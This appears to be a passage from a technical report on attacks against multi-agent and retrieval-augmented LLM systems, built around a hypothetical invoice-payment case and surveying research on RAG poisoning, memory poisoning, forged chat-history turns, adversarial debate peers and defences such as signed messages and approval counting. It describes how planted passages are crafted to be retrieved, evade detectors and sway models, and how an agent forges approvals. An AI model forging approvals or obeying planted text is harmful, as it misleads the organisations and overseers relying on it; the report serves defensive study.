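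Debate can lower the accuracy of a later vote by making the agents' errors more alike. Three independent agents that are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 89.6% of the time. If discussion brings them to the same answer every time but leaves each agent's accuracy unchanged, the majority is right only 80% of the time. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) notes that voting loses its theoretical guarantee when the voters' errors are correlated, and can then make a wrong answer final.

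The theorem assumes that nobody is attacking the debate, but the formula extends easily to that case. If *f* of the *n* answers come from an attacker who is always wrong, the expected value of *c* falls to (*n* − *f*)*p*, and

E[*p*′] = *p*[1 − *f*/(*S* + *n*)].

With *S* = 5, *n* = 5 and one attacker, an honest agent's expected accuracy falls from 80% to 72% in one round. If the agents vote independently, they avoid this loss, although the attacker still has a vote.

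Later work identifies conditions under which debate does better. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that debate improves expected accuracy if agents give more weight to confident answers and confidence correlates with correctness. An attacker can break that condition by claiming to be certain. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) argues that training can improve how models criticise what they read, which would also move them towards the correct answer. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale result with a 2025 theorem by Hu and colleagues, which gives conditions for debate to beat a majority vote. The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about how agents learn from their peers.

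In *When Debate Helps* (2026), Qwen3-4B consistently did better with debate than with voting, while the older Qwen2.5-3B gained little. The voting rule may matter less when all agents are honest. *HCP-MAD* (2026) reports 52.53% accuracy on GPQA with a majority vote of independent agents and 54.04% with its own weighted vote. These percentages fit a set of 198 questions, so the difference would be only three questions.

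The decision rule can matter much more under attack. Three colluders among five agents always defeat a majority vote, but they usually failed against the GPT-4o orchestrator in Liu and colleagues' tests. The orchestrator resists them by reading the agents' arguments, which also exposes it to persuasion. Choi and colleagues improved debate by letting agents keep an answer that matched the previous majority, or sometimes adopt the majority's answer. An attacker who created a false majority could use the same rules to protect the wrong answer.

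### Why live debates and scripted peers give different results

In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, four scripted peers overturned 22.8% of correct MMLU answers and 71.0% of correct SimpleQA answers. In the live debates of Liu and colleagues, honest agents abandoned only 3.26% of their correct answers. Several differences between these tests probably contribute to the gap, but no experiment has varied them all separately.

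Models differ greatly in how readily they change their answers. In the 2024 debates, GPT-4o agents resisted a persuasive peer, while GPT-3.5 agents did not. In the ten-agent discussions, HY3 and GPT-OSS-120B each knew 85% of one set of facts beforehand. With three adversaries, HY3 ended with the false answer on 25% of the facts it had known, and GPT-OSS-120B on 80%. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) found that influence depends on the combination of models and that small models can persuade larger ones. The rate at which a model changes its answers among copies of itself may therefore not apply to a mixed group.

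Access to evidence probably matters at least as much. The honest agents in the collusion tests could search documents again after reading a false answer, and were instructed to report what they found. The agents in *Believed but Not Said* had only their memory and the conversation, much like Hussain and Nielbo's models. The type of task also matters, as it did when those models reasoned before answering.

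Scripted groups are often unanimous, but in a group of two honest agents and three colluders, each honest agent also reads the other's answer. If that answer is correct, it gives the agent a reason to resist the colluders. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) found that, in every setting it tested, adding an honest peer from another model family reduced the number of initially correct answers that ended up wrong.

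A system's final answer can fail to show whether its agents were persuaded. An orchestrator may choose the correct answer after some agents have been persuaded to abandon it, or choose the colluders' answer while the honest agents still disagree. Scripted-peer experiments usually stop at one model's revised answer, so they do not measure how the final answer is chosen.

The invoice system lacks much of the protection that the live debates had. In those debates, the honest agents had normally answered before the orchestrator decided, so it could compare competing claims. In the invoice system, the reader's forged approvals arrive before the checker and the accountant have answered.

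## False agreement in retrieved documents and user-supplied histories

In the invoice case, the false approvals begin in a document, and the agent that reads it then posts them to the bus. An agent that searches a document store can encounter false agreement there directly. In Hu and Qu's tests, a wrong answer presented as a retrieved reference overturned about as many correct answers as one attributed to a panel of experts.

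### How a document reaches the prompt

*Retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, gives a language model passages from an outside collection along with the question. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into two phases. When a document arrives, software cuts it into *chunks* of limited length and builds an index entry for each. The entry can hold word counts, an *embedding* (a list of numbers that represents the chunk's meaning), or both. When someone asks a question, a *retriever* scores every chunk for its similarity to the question and selects the *k* highest-scoring chunks. The software then pastes them into the prompt, and the model writes its answer.

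Embedding-based retrieval scores a text *T* for a question *Q* as Sim(*f*(*Q*), *f*(*T*)), where *f* turns text into an embedding and Sim measures how close two embeddings are. The formula does not include the writer's identity, and the prompt may not either. The template that Hu and colleagues give lists the selected chunks as numbered items above the question and has no field for an author.

Suppose the dishonest supplier can upload files to the invoice company's document store. It adds a bank letter, a customer notice, meeting minutes, an audit summary and an FAQ page, all with the same new account number. When an agent asks which account the supplier uses, the search returns all five because they closely match the question, and the model reads five passages that agree. Their agreement is not evidence that the number is correct, because the supplier would have written all five either way.

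This attack requires little access. According to *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), researchers usually assume that the attacker can write to part of the collection, cannot control what users ask, and has limited access to the retriever and the model.

### PoisonedRAG's two conditions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set two conditions for a planted text. The retriever must select it for the target question (the *retrieval condition*), and it must lead the model to the attacker's answer when the model reads it as context (the *generation condition*). To meet both, they built each text from two parts, one that resembled the question and one, about 30 words long, that supported the false answer.

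They added five such texts for each of 100 questions to collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of questions from Natural Questions, a set based on real web searches. The rate was 99% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, and 91% on MS-MARCO, a set of search queries.

Each condition also failed as the theory predicts. On Natural Questions, texts that only repeated the question filled all the retrieved places but produced the target answer just 3% of the time. The supporting passages without the question-like part filled 48% of the places and produced the target answer 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the supporting passages alone filled 99% of the places and always produced it, so a false statement about the right subject may need no special wording to reach the model.

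The original results do not show how models weigh false passages against true ones, because the model received almost no true ones. The retriever selected five passages per question and the attacker had planted five, so on Natural Questions an average of 4.8 of the five selected passages came from the attacker.

### One false passage or five

In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) repeated the attack with one planted passage and with five. Their main model was Llama-3-8B, which again read five passages for each of 100 questions. They counted an attack as successful if the target answer appeared anywhere in the output. They also tested whether keeping only one of the planted passages was enough to reproduce the result.

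| | HotpotQA, one planted | HotpotQA, five planted | Natural Questions, one planted | Natural Questions, five planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers containing the target | 60 | 96 | 64 | 92 |
| Of these, one planted passage was enough | 57 | 96 | 60 | 91 |
| Of these, the score-gap detector caught | 59 | 0 | 32 | 1 |

Some of these successes are not due to the attack, since 17 answers on HotpotQA contained the target even without planted text. But the pattern held for a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, on which the attack succeeded 57 and 95 times on HotpotQA.

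Five false passages work much better than one, though one is often enough. Agreement among the five may be part of the reason, but the prompt holds only five passages, so each added false one also displaces a genuine one. The test cannot separate these two effects. A system that retrieved 20 passages would leave room for genuine ones, unless the attacker also planted more.

The detector's failure has a simpler explanation. It looks for unusual gaps between the passages' similarity scores, with a threshold that flags about 1% of honest contexts. A single passage written for the question probably stands out because it scores far above ordinary passages. When all five passages come from the attacker, their scores are likely to be similar, leaving no gap to detect. Detectors that look for an outlier agent on a message bus have the same weakness once most of the messages are false.

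Dahal and Xiong also looked for attacks in which a planted passage works only in combination with an honest one. These were far less reliable than planting a complete false statement. Of 311 attempts with Llama-3-8B, 27 produced the target answer, but only 7 of those needed both passages. With Llama-3.1-70B, none did.

An attacker can also use a single document to rebut the honest evidence in advance. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) tested a passage that names the correct answer and denies it, comparing it with four earlier single-document attacks on eight models from four vendors. The denial was the most influential part of the passage, but the most effective attack varied by model, so a test on one model is a poor guide to the risk for another.

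### A claim divided among several documents

An attacker can also make each document less conspicuous. In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) split the support for a false claim among five short documents. About 24 of the roughly 120 words in each paragraph favoured the claim, and the rest were ordinary material on the subject. For example, one document stressed convenient details, and another treated the claim as familiar background.

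The researchers tested 108 combinations of question set, retriever, number of retrieved passages, databases and model, then used a regression to estimate how much each choice changed the attack's success rate.

| Change to the system | Average change in attack success |
|---|---|
| Attacker plants documents in two databases instead of one | +11.0 points |
| The model is gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | +8.8 points |
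| Retriever selects five passages instead of two | +7.6 points |
| System uses two databases instead of one | −8.4 points |
| Retriever uses links between documents instead of word matching | −6.4 points |

On these estimates, a second database lowers the attack's success by 8.4 points if it stays clean. If the attacker poisons both, the attack's success is 2.6 points higher than with a single poisoned database. Pereira and colleagues attribute the benefit of a clean database to the diversity of its evidence, but their second database was a copy of the first and held no new evidence. The system became safer because the model was more likely to read clean passages, including duplicates, so repetition seems to have helped the defense in the same way it helps an attacker.

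They also report that most of the text in these documents looks normal, whereas an older attack left many openly false passages. They based this comparison on their own score, which gives the most points to sentences that state the false claim directly. The attack was designed to avoid such sentences, so it was almost certain to do well on this measure, and the result is little evidence of how other detectors would perform. The finding is consistent with *Lying with Truths*, where no single statement was false.

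### Tests on realistic collections

The early experiments made retrieval easier for the attacker than many working systems would. Hu and colleagues point out that researchers often used very short documents, which do not need to be split into chunks. In a longer document, a chunk boundary can separate the text that gets it retrieved from the text that supports the false answer. Users may also phrase the question differently than the attacker expected, and in tests by Hu and colleagues, slight rewording could halve an attack's effectiveness.

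*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference by adding chunking and a *reranker*, a second model that reads the question with each candidate passage and reorders the results. Rerankers favour passages that make sense alone and answer the question directly. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 88.2% in the simple system to 13.25% in the fuller one. On HotpotQA it fell from 87.6% to 16.7%.

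The researchers then wrote texts for the fuller system, so that each chunk would carry the whole false claim and still rank well. The attack's success rate rose to 92.2% on Natural Questions and 91.8% on HotpotQA. Chunking and reranking had stopped the earlier attack, which ignored them, but gave little protection against this one. The attacker did have a substantial advantage in being able to practise on models from the same family as the target's reranker. Nie and colleagues describe a weaker version for attackers who can see only the reranker's scores.

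These percentages also depend on a loose definition of success. In the simple system, GPT-4o was 32.6% accurate on Natural Questions under PoisonedRAG, while the attack succeeded 88.2% of the time. These figures add up to 120.8%, so if both cover the same questions, at least a fifth of the responses counted as both correct answers and successful attacks, presumably because they mentioned both the correct answer and the attacker's.

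### Defences that depend on how success is counted

Dahal and Xiong show how much this matters for judging a defence. They adapted TrustRAG, which filters suspicious passages and then uses the model's own knowledge to settle conflicts. On HotpotQA with one planted passage, the target answer appeared in 60 outputs both with and without the defence. TrustRAG looked useless because it had removed the target answer from 20 outputs but introduced it in 20 others.

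The researchers read those 40 pairs of answers and found that 16 of the 20 improvements were real, but only 6 of the 20 new failures were. In the other 14, the defended model mentioned the false answer only to question or reject it. A language model judging whether each output endorsed the false answer found 35 endorsements without the defence and 11 with it. The judge's definite verdicts matched those of human readers in 64 of 69 cases, but it gave no definite verdict on many other outputs.

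A simple instruction to be careful with unreliable evidence made matters worse, raising endorsements from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions. Gong and colleagues had found that labelling a teammate's message as unverified made no detectable difference, so neither test supports using a general warning as a defence.

Another defence, adapted from a system called RobustRAG, has the model answer from separate passages and then combines the results. With one planted passage on Natural Questions, it reduced endorsements of the false answer from 42 to 20. It offers little protection when one writer can supply all the passages. With five planted, the model endorsed the false answer in 57% of the cases that the judge could decide for both defences, compared with 3% for TrustRAG.

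TrustRAG does better because it uses the model's own knowledge, which the attacker did not write. It would lose that advantage on a question about the checker's decision, which no model learned in training. It is also unclear how much TrustRAG harms answers to questions without planted text. In a test on 200 such questions from HotpotQA, the judge could not decide whether 147 of TrustRAG's answers were correct.

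Results from encyclopedia questions may not apply to a company's files. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) treats a collection's subject matter as a separate security variable and notes that one filtering defence had limited effect on technical documents. It also cites a benchmark of 13 attacks and 7 defences, in which combined defences worked better than single ones but left some risk.

### Whether repetition outweighs credibility

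In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether 13 open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters would trust one official record over several anonymous pages. They wrote pairs of tables about fictional people, places and products. The tables in each pair differed in one fact, such as a date of birth. Because the subjects were invented, the models had no prior knowledge of them.

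The researchers measured how the models' choice changed when each table had a named source. If *C* is the prompt without sources and *C*′ the same prompt with them, the preference for the source of answer *A* is

P(*A* | *C*′) − P(*A* | *C*).

The models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts. All the models also preferred a table with any source to one with no source.

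Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against a claim from social media, which they presented in three ways.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| In two identical tables from two different accounts | 33.9 points |
| In two identical tables from the same account | 30.0 points |
| In one table that named both accounts | 6.2 points |

Showing the table twice reversed every model's preference for the government, even when both copies came from the same account. Naming a second account without repeating the table changed little, and the models still favoured the government. In this experiment, repetition outweighed credibility, and nearly all of the effect came from the second copy of the text rather than the second supporter. Credibility still had some influence, because repetition had a stronger effect when neither claim had a source.

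This appears to contradict Hu and Qu, who found that repeating one anonymous line six times made it less persuasive. Their models already had an answer to an exam question, and the repeated line was the only text that contradicted it. Schuster and colleagues gave the models two conflicting texts and no other information. An orchestrator that has to find out what the checker decided is closer to the situation Schuster and colleagues tested.

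The models had to choose one of two answers without reasoning first, and real documents would rarely be identical. Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore repetition weakened the bias toward repeated text, but usually not enough to restore the original order of preference. Training Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer with and without the extra copy, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, worked better. In conflicts between a government source and repeated text with no source, the bias fell by 79.2%, while the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source.

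Deleting duplicates would have been enough in this experiment, but it would fail against the supplier's five documents because each is worded differently. Software that removed every passage with the same conclusion would also delete genuine confirmation.

### Memory as a delayed message

Text in an agent's memory can keep influencing the agent after the text's source is gone, as Wang and colleagues warned about OpenClaw. When several agents share one memory store, a false statement that enters during one agent's session can also influence another's.

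Suppose the reader processes a supplier's letter in March and saves the note "The accountant has confirmed the supplier's new bank details", although the accountant has confirmed nothing. In June, a different agent preparing a payment searches the memory for the supplier's name and retrieves the note as an established finding. The letter is not in that agent's prompt, and the accountant may have no record of the March session to check the claim against.

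Retrieval from such a memory works much like retrieval from documents, so PoisonedRAG's two conditions also apply. The attacker does not need to know when someone will ask. If each later session independently has a 5% chance of retrieving the note, the chance of at least one retrieval in 40 sessions is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. A memory note is also short enough to fit in one chunk, which removes one obstacle that weakened PoisonedRAG in realistic systems.

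The agent in June may also write its own summary, "bank details confirmed". The store then holds two notes from two agents, both based on the same letter, and a third agent that retrieves both sees agreement. The retrieval experiments above use each question only once, so they do not measure this build-up, but the results of Schuster and colleagues suggest that the second note could have a large effect.

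Jamshidi, Nikanjam and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Control for Robust Contextual Reasoning in LLMs*, describe the process with a simple equation. If *c*ₜ is the accepted context at turn *t* and *y*ₜ the output that the system selects, the next context is

*c*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*c*ₜ, *y*ₜ),

where *U* is the rule for updating the memory. A false claim in *y*ₜ becomes part of the material that shapes every later output. Their system keeps new, untrusted text apart from the accepted context and marks where each piece came from. Three models propose answers, and a controller selects one by checking its support in the accepted record, its agreement with the other two answers, and how far the new text has moved the conversation. If the conversation moves too far, the controller returns to an earlier state.

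They report that no injection succeeded against the controller in 500 turns. The design could still accept a forged approval, because all three models read the same incoming text and their agreement is therefore not independent evidence. If a false approval enters the accepted record, later claims that fit it will appear to have support.

### Earlier turns that no model produced

A chat history is also a kind of memory, and in some applications only the user has a copy. In a *client-held* design, the program on the user's side stores the conversation and sends all of it with each new message. In a *server-held* design, the application stores the conversation and accepts only the new message and a conversation identifier.

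By default, the developer's program keeps the conversation history for Anthropic's Messages API. The program can write Claude's earlier turns itself, for example to show the model a good answer. But if it also accepts the history from the user's browser without comparing it with a stored copy, the user can add a turn in which the assistant promises a refund or the checker approves an invoice. The program will then pass that turn on under whatever role the user chose.

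Keeping the history on the server blocks that route. The user can still type that the accountant has approved the payment, but the claim appears only in the user's own message. However, the stored history is only as reliable as its sources. For example, an application that lets users import old conversations may save a fabricated turn and later treat it as genuine.

Ni and Zou's tests suggest that false turns could influence a model. Hiding a correct first answer made Qwen3.5-4B far more likely to adopt its peers' answer and Llama-3.1-8B somewhat less likely, so a visible earlier answer can strongly affect the next one. A model like Qwen3.5-4B might stick to a planted wrong answer just as firmly, but this is an inference from tests that used genuine answers.

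An attacker who cannot edit the history can have a similar effect by imitating it. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* reports that tool output can pass for a whole conversation, so an agent that reads a web page containing an invented exchange might treat that exchange as part of its own history. Keeping the real history on a server would not prevent this, because the false turns arrive inside a document.

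### Four channels compared

| Channel | Who can write | How long the text lasts | Who reads it | What can show its origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message bus | Member agents, and outsiders who gain access | Usually one task, longer if agents save it | All subscribers, or one named receiver | The sender recorded by the software, if the system keeps it |
| Document store | Anyone who can upload to or edit a source | Until someone removes it from the index | Anyone whose question retrieves it | Upload account, source address and edit history |
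| Shared memory | Any agent or program allowed to save notes | Across sessions, until deletion or expiry | Any agent that later searches the memory | The writing agent, session and original source, if saved with the note |
| User-supplied history | The user, or the program that sends the history | As long as the client keeps sending it | Usually one model in one conversation | The application's own copy of the turns, if it has one |

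A false approval does damage fastest on a bus, where several agents may act on it within seconds. In a document store or a shared memory, it may do nothing for months and then reach people and agents that the attacker has never dealt with. Origin is also harder to establish in these two channels, because an upload account identifies who added a file, but not whether five accounts belong to one supplier or whether two notes rest on the same letter.

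User-supplied history differs from the other three because the person who writes it is often the person the model acts for. A user who inserts a false assistant turn into a private conversation misleads only their own assistant. This crosses no security boundary, even though the transcript counts as fabricated under the definition used for the bus. The same is true of someone who adds a false document to a collection that nobody else uses.

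The edit becomes an attack when it has effects outside that conversation. A support system may forward the history to an employee, who then honours a refund that the assistant never promised. An orchestrator may release company money because the history contains a fabricated approval from the accountant. The edit can also be an attack when nobody else reads the conversation, if the user is trying to get around the provider's rules by making it appear that the model has already agreed to a request it would normally refuse.

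## Controls on who can write and how agreement is counted

The reader's message can release the payment only if three conditions hold: the reader can post where the orchestrator looks for approvals, the orchestrator mistakes text in that message for decisions by two other agents, and the orchestrator can pay based solely on its own interpretation. Ordinary software can intervene at each of these points without judging whether the wording is suspicious or relying on an instruction that tells a model to resist its peers.

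### Limiting who can write

A write permission can depend on the agent, the topic and the task. The invoice company could create one topic for summaries and another for approvals. For each invoice, the reader could post only to the summaries topic, and only the checker and the accountant could post to the approvals topic. The permissions would expire when the company closed the invoice, so a compromised agent could not add an approval to it later.

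A program should enforce these permissions, because a model might act on a false claim about who holds them. *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, a chapter of OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard, lists requirements at three levels, of which level 1 is the most basic. At level 1, the software that runs the agents must restrict which tools each agent can use and which values it can pass to them. At level 2, application code or a policy engine must make every access decision, and nothing a model writes can override those decisions. If a supplier then wrote in a letter that the reader may approve small invoices, the reader's permissions would not change.

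Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lists two common faults in such systems. One is a permission that lets any account start, stop or modify any workflow, so an attacker could start a payment without forging a message. The other is monitoring that covers each agent's health but misses unexpected communication between agents.

With separate topics, the reader can no longer post an approval as its own entry, but its summary still contains the two false approvals. An orchestrator that reads both topics as text could still pay. The restriction also limits collaboration to some extent, since a reader that notices a forged letterhead cannot warn its colleagues in the approvals topic. In the BusMA tests, accuracy was lower when workers could not contact one another. The company could add a third topic for open discussion, as long as nothing posted there can release money.

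### Recording the sender

If each agent has to prove its identity with a key or token when it connects, the bus can identify a message's sender from the connection that delivered it. The bus should then fill in the sender field itself and overwrite any name the writer supplied. This is enough within one program that the company controls. When messages pass through queues or other companies' servers, the receiver must also trust each of those systems to preserve the sender's name.

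A digital signature removes the need for that trust. The sending agent's software computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the message, and signs it with a private key *k*. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the result. The signature should cover every field that affects what the message means:

*σ* = Sign(*k*, *H*(sender, receiver, conversation, sequence number, time, body)).

An impostor cannot produce the signature *σ* without the key, and an interceptor who changes a word changes the hash. If someone replays the accountant's approval of January's invoice in another conversation, the conversation identifier will be wrong. A replay within the same conversation will repeat a sequence number. A gap in the numbers exposes a missing message, unless the missing message is the latest one. Signatures would therefore have stopped the Agent-in-the-Middle attack, which altered messages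 on their way to one agent.

AWS recommends signing messages that pass through queues and event buses. It also recommends separate keys for each trust zone, so that one leaked key exposes less of the system.

Small omissions can undo much of this protection. Velida's *Preventing Insecure Inter-Agent Communication in AI Agents* gives sample code, based on OWASP's guidance, for a hypothetical group of health agents. The code rejects any message that is more than five minutes old or repeats a *nonce*, a number the sender should use only once. But the signature covers only hashes of the message's content and of the conversation, not the receiver, the time or the nonce. Someone who controlled a server along the route could therefore capture a signed approval, give it a new time and nonce, and send it again. The code stores fingerprints that could reveal the repetition, but it never compares new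 messages with them. At level 2, the OWASP chapter requires integrity protection for the full payload and protection against replay.

Hashes can protect the log as well. If each record includes the hash of the record before it, then

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, record ᵢ),

and anyone who alters an old record has to recompute every later hash. A copy of the latest hash on a separate system would expose the change.

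These controls do not stop a genuine agent from sending false content. The signing software signs whatever the reader's model writes, so the message with the two forged approvals gets a valid signature. Velida notes that a compromised agent can sign false data, and adds a check that each reply contains the expected type of data and is not unusually long. This check can reject malformed replies, but it still accepts false data of the expected type and a normal length.

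In the invoice case, signatures let an investigator prove that the reader wrote both approvals, but an orchestrator that reads only the text can still accept them. Verifying signatures need not use any tokens, because software can do it before building the prompt, but it adds some delay if a remote service holds the keys. Velida also points out that if the shared store of used nonces fails, replayed messages can get through until it recovers. Rejecting all messages during the failure would prevent this but would also halt payments.

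### What the agent protocols require

The invoice company can impose these rules because it runs every agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues call this *singular governance* in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report for the Australian government. Under *federated governance*, several organisations share an environment and have to agree on rules. In *open environments*, there is no central authority, and many controls are impossible for a single organisation to apply.

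If suppliers sent invoices through their own agents, the companies would need a common protocol. One option is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google proposed in April 2025. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes it as an open standard for independent agents, including those built on different frameworks or by different vendors. Version 1.0 requires an authorisation check on every operation, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post from an open-source project for connecting agents. For example, a server must verify a caller's access before it reveals whether a task exists. The protocol does not specify who should have that access. SecureW2's *A2A Protocol Security* explains that each implementer has to write those rules.

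The table compares the protocol's provisions, as *A2A Protocol*, an independent guide to version 1.0, and AGNTCY describe them, with the OWASP chapter.

| Control | A2A 1.0 | OWASP chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | HTTPS required in production | Required at level 1 |
| Authentication | Servers must authenticate every request | Both sides must authenticate, level 1 |
| Authorisation | A check on every operation, with rules left to the implementer | Detailed policies enforced by software, level 1 |
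| Integrity and replay | HTTPS protects messages in transit; agents can sign their public descriptions | Full-payload integrity and replay protection, level 2 |

A2A puts the caller's credentials in the header of the web request, not in the message. Google Cloud's documentation for the A2A message object lists identifiers for the message, the conversation and the task, but no field for the sending agent's name. In *ra2a 0.10.1*, an unofficial A2A library, the object's role field can only be "user", "agent" or unspecified. Software that passes on the message without the caller's identity therefore loses the sender's authenticated identity. AutoGen also loses this identity when it builds a prompt, because it keeps only the name in the message's *source* field. If the orchestrator forwards the reader's message to the accountant, the accountant's server authenticates the orchestrator, although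 a signature from the reader would still identify the original writer.

Agents publish their skills and login requirements in an *Agent Card*. A valid signature shows who signed the card and that nobody has changed it since. As *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out, the signature does not show that the agent is safe, and each operator has to decide which signers to trust.

A dishonest agent can sign a card that describes it flatteringly. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and a Gemini Pro model choose between agents for 106 flight-booking tasks. The models chose the agent with the more positive description about 98% of the time, and 84% of the time when the two descriptions were closer in tone. A list of approved agents would prevent a model from choosing an unknown agent because of its description, but new partners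 would have to wait for approval.

Another standard, the Natural Language Interaction Protocol, also has no required field for the sender. *The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents* (Xing, Topaloglu and colleagues, 2026) lists three required fields, for the content, its format and a more specific subformat. A message can carry an authentication token as a piece of content. Xing and colleagues argue that a common message layer gives companies one place to check identity, permissions and provenance. The software there should remove any token before it builds a prompt, because the OWASP chapter requires companies to keep credentials out of a model's context.

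### Rendering messages and counting approvals

Once the bus has verified the sender, the software should label each entry in the model's prompt with that identity instead of a *source* name, which an outside program can choose freely. It should also ensure that the message body cannot imitate the start of another entry.

If the software marks each entry with tags in angle brackets but inserts the body unchanged, the reader can include a closing tag followed by an opening tag with the checker's name, and the prompt will seem to contain a message from the checker. Replacing every angle bracket in the body with an escape code prevents this. The text stays readable, and a program can recover exactly one list of senders and bodies from the prompt. A model could still be misled. Ye and colleagues found that models may infer a text's source from its style instead of its markers.

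A program should therefore count the approvals. The checker and the accountant would each submit a record with an invoice number, a hash of the invoice and a decision of either "approve" or "reject". Let *S* be the set of authenticated senders with a valid approval of the current version. The payment can go ahead only if

{checker, accountant} ⊆ *S*.

Repeated messages don't increase the count, because a set contains each sender only once. The reader's message doesn't increase it either, whatever names it contains. The same kind of count would ignore the invented peers in Cui and Du's debates, leaving only the agents the attacker really controlled. If someone changes the bank details after the checker approves, the hash no longer matches and the checker has to approve the new version. A fixed decision field also avoids matching "approve" inside "disapprove".

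The approval rule has to name the agents whose approval is required. If it accepted any two registered accounts, two of the false auditors on Microsoft's platform would count as independent approvers.

With this rule, the reader's forgery produces no valid approvals, so the payment waits. However, the checker and the accountant may read the forgery before they decide, and it may lead one or both to submit a genuine approval. The rule also delays urgent payments when the accountant is unavailable and requires another model call when an approval is in the wrong format.

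### Agreement when some participants are faulty

Distributed computing offers a way to keep shared records consistent when some participants lie. A *Byzantine* participant can behave arbitrarily, for instance by telling different things to different peers. Without signatures, *N* participants can reliably agree despite *f* Byzantine ones only if

*N* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

Three servers cannot reliably agree if one of them may send false messages. Suppose server A sends server C the order "pay", but server B reports to C that A's order was "reject". If B's report is false, C must follow A's order and record "pay". If A instead sent conflicting orders, C receives the same messages and cannot tell the difference, so it still records "pay". B is in the same position and records "reject", the order it received from A, so the two honest servers disagree. With four servers, the honest ones can exchange the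 orders they received and follow the majority.

Signatures would let B prove what A had ordered, so honest servers could agree with fewer participants if messages always arrived within a known time. If delays have no limit, the bound applies even with signatures. A server can wait for only *N* − *f* replies, because *f* servers may never answer. Any two groups of that size share at least *N* − 2*f* members. The overlap is certain to include an honest server only if *N* − 2*f* > *f*, which gives *N* > 3*f*.

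Several companies could use such a protocol to run copies of one bus, and their honest servers would hold the same messages in the same order. This would stop an agent from sending different peers different versions of what should be one shared message. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, that attack succeeded far less often than telling every peer the same lie.

Servers can agree on a message whose content is false. For example, four servers can agree that the reader posted two approvals, although neither approval is real. Agreement protocols guarantee that if all honest participants start with the same value, they will settle on it, even if it is wrong. The protocols also assume that at most *f* participants fail, but if five copies of the checker run on one model and read the same misleading letter, all five may fail together.

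For the invoice company, which runs a single bus, such a protocol would add overhead without stopping the forgery. Tolerating one faulty server takes four servers, and tolerating two takes seven. If each of *N* servers sends one message to every other, a round takes *N*(*N* − 1) messages, which is 12 for four servers and 42 for seven. If the servers are ordinary programs, the messages add delay but use no model tokens.

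### Keeping judgements independent

The software can keep the forged approvals from influencing the checker and the accountant by withholding the reader's summary until both have stored a first decision. Each would work from the original invoice and its own records. They could then read one another's answers and raise objections, while the program kept the first decisions and required a reason for any change. The OWASP chapter does not require independent first answers or specify how to count agreement among agents.

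Collecting first answers separately can also save tokens. If *n* agents each read the others' answers of *m* tokens, one round of discussion adds *n*(*n* − 1)*m* tokens of input. For five agents and 300-token answers, that is 6,000 tokens. However, an agent cannot use what another agent has discovered in its first decision. If the checker knows that someone has amended the purchase order, the accountant learns this only later. A discussion after the first decisions would correct this but add another round of delay.

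Agents that decide separately can still rely on the same false document. Suppose the checker cites the supplier's letter, the accountant cites a memory note based on that letter, and a third agent cites a contract. Their three citations trace back to only two original sources. If each independent source multiplies the odds of a claim by 4, these two multiply them by 4² = 16, not 4³ = 64. Two agents that read the same letter can catch each other's reading mistakes, but their agreement is no evidence that the letter is true.

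To count a shared source once, the system has to keep the source's identifier with every claim and memory note. The software should record which documents it gave each agent, because an agent may omit a source or invent one. This method can undercount evidence, since an agent may receive a document and never use it. It can also overcount if one supplier uploads five letters from five unconnected accounts.

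### Checking against an outside record

An outside record can expose a false claim that every agent accepts. *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus* (Bashir, Han and Shamszaman, 2025) tested this with an AI doctor that had to prescribe treatments for common illnesses. Four AI assistants all recommended the same wrong treatment, citing vague safety concerns and updated protocols. A separate verifier could check the doctor's decision against clinical guidelines and replace it.

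The main test used 50 questions and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Bashir and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the final prescription differed from the reference answer in any way, including in dose.

| How the doctor decided | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Always accepted agreement among more than three assistants | 100% |
| Had instructions to respect the majority | 98% |
| Reasoned without instructions about the majority | 98% |
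| Had instructions to respect the majority, with the verifier added | 0% |

In one case, the reference treatment for high blood pressure was lisinopril. The assistants recommended hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, and the doctor prescribed it. In a second run with the verifier, the doctor again leaned towards hydroxyzine, but the verifier restored lisinopril.

The experiment exaggerates the strength of both the attack and the defence. The 100% rate follows from a rule that makes the doctor accept the assistants' answer. When the doctor had no instructions about the majority, it often named the right drug but the wrong dose, which counted as a successful attack. Bashir and colleagues report no test without attackers, so some of these errors might have occurred anyway. They also conclude that coordinated agreement is more dangerous than scattered misinformation, but report no results for attackers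 that contradicted one another.

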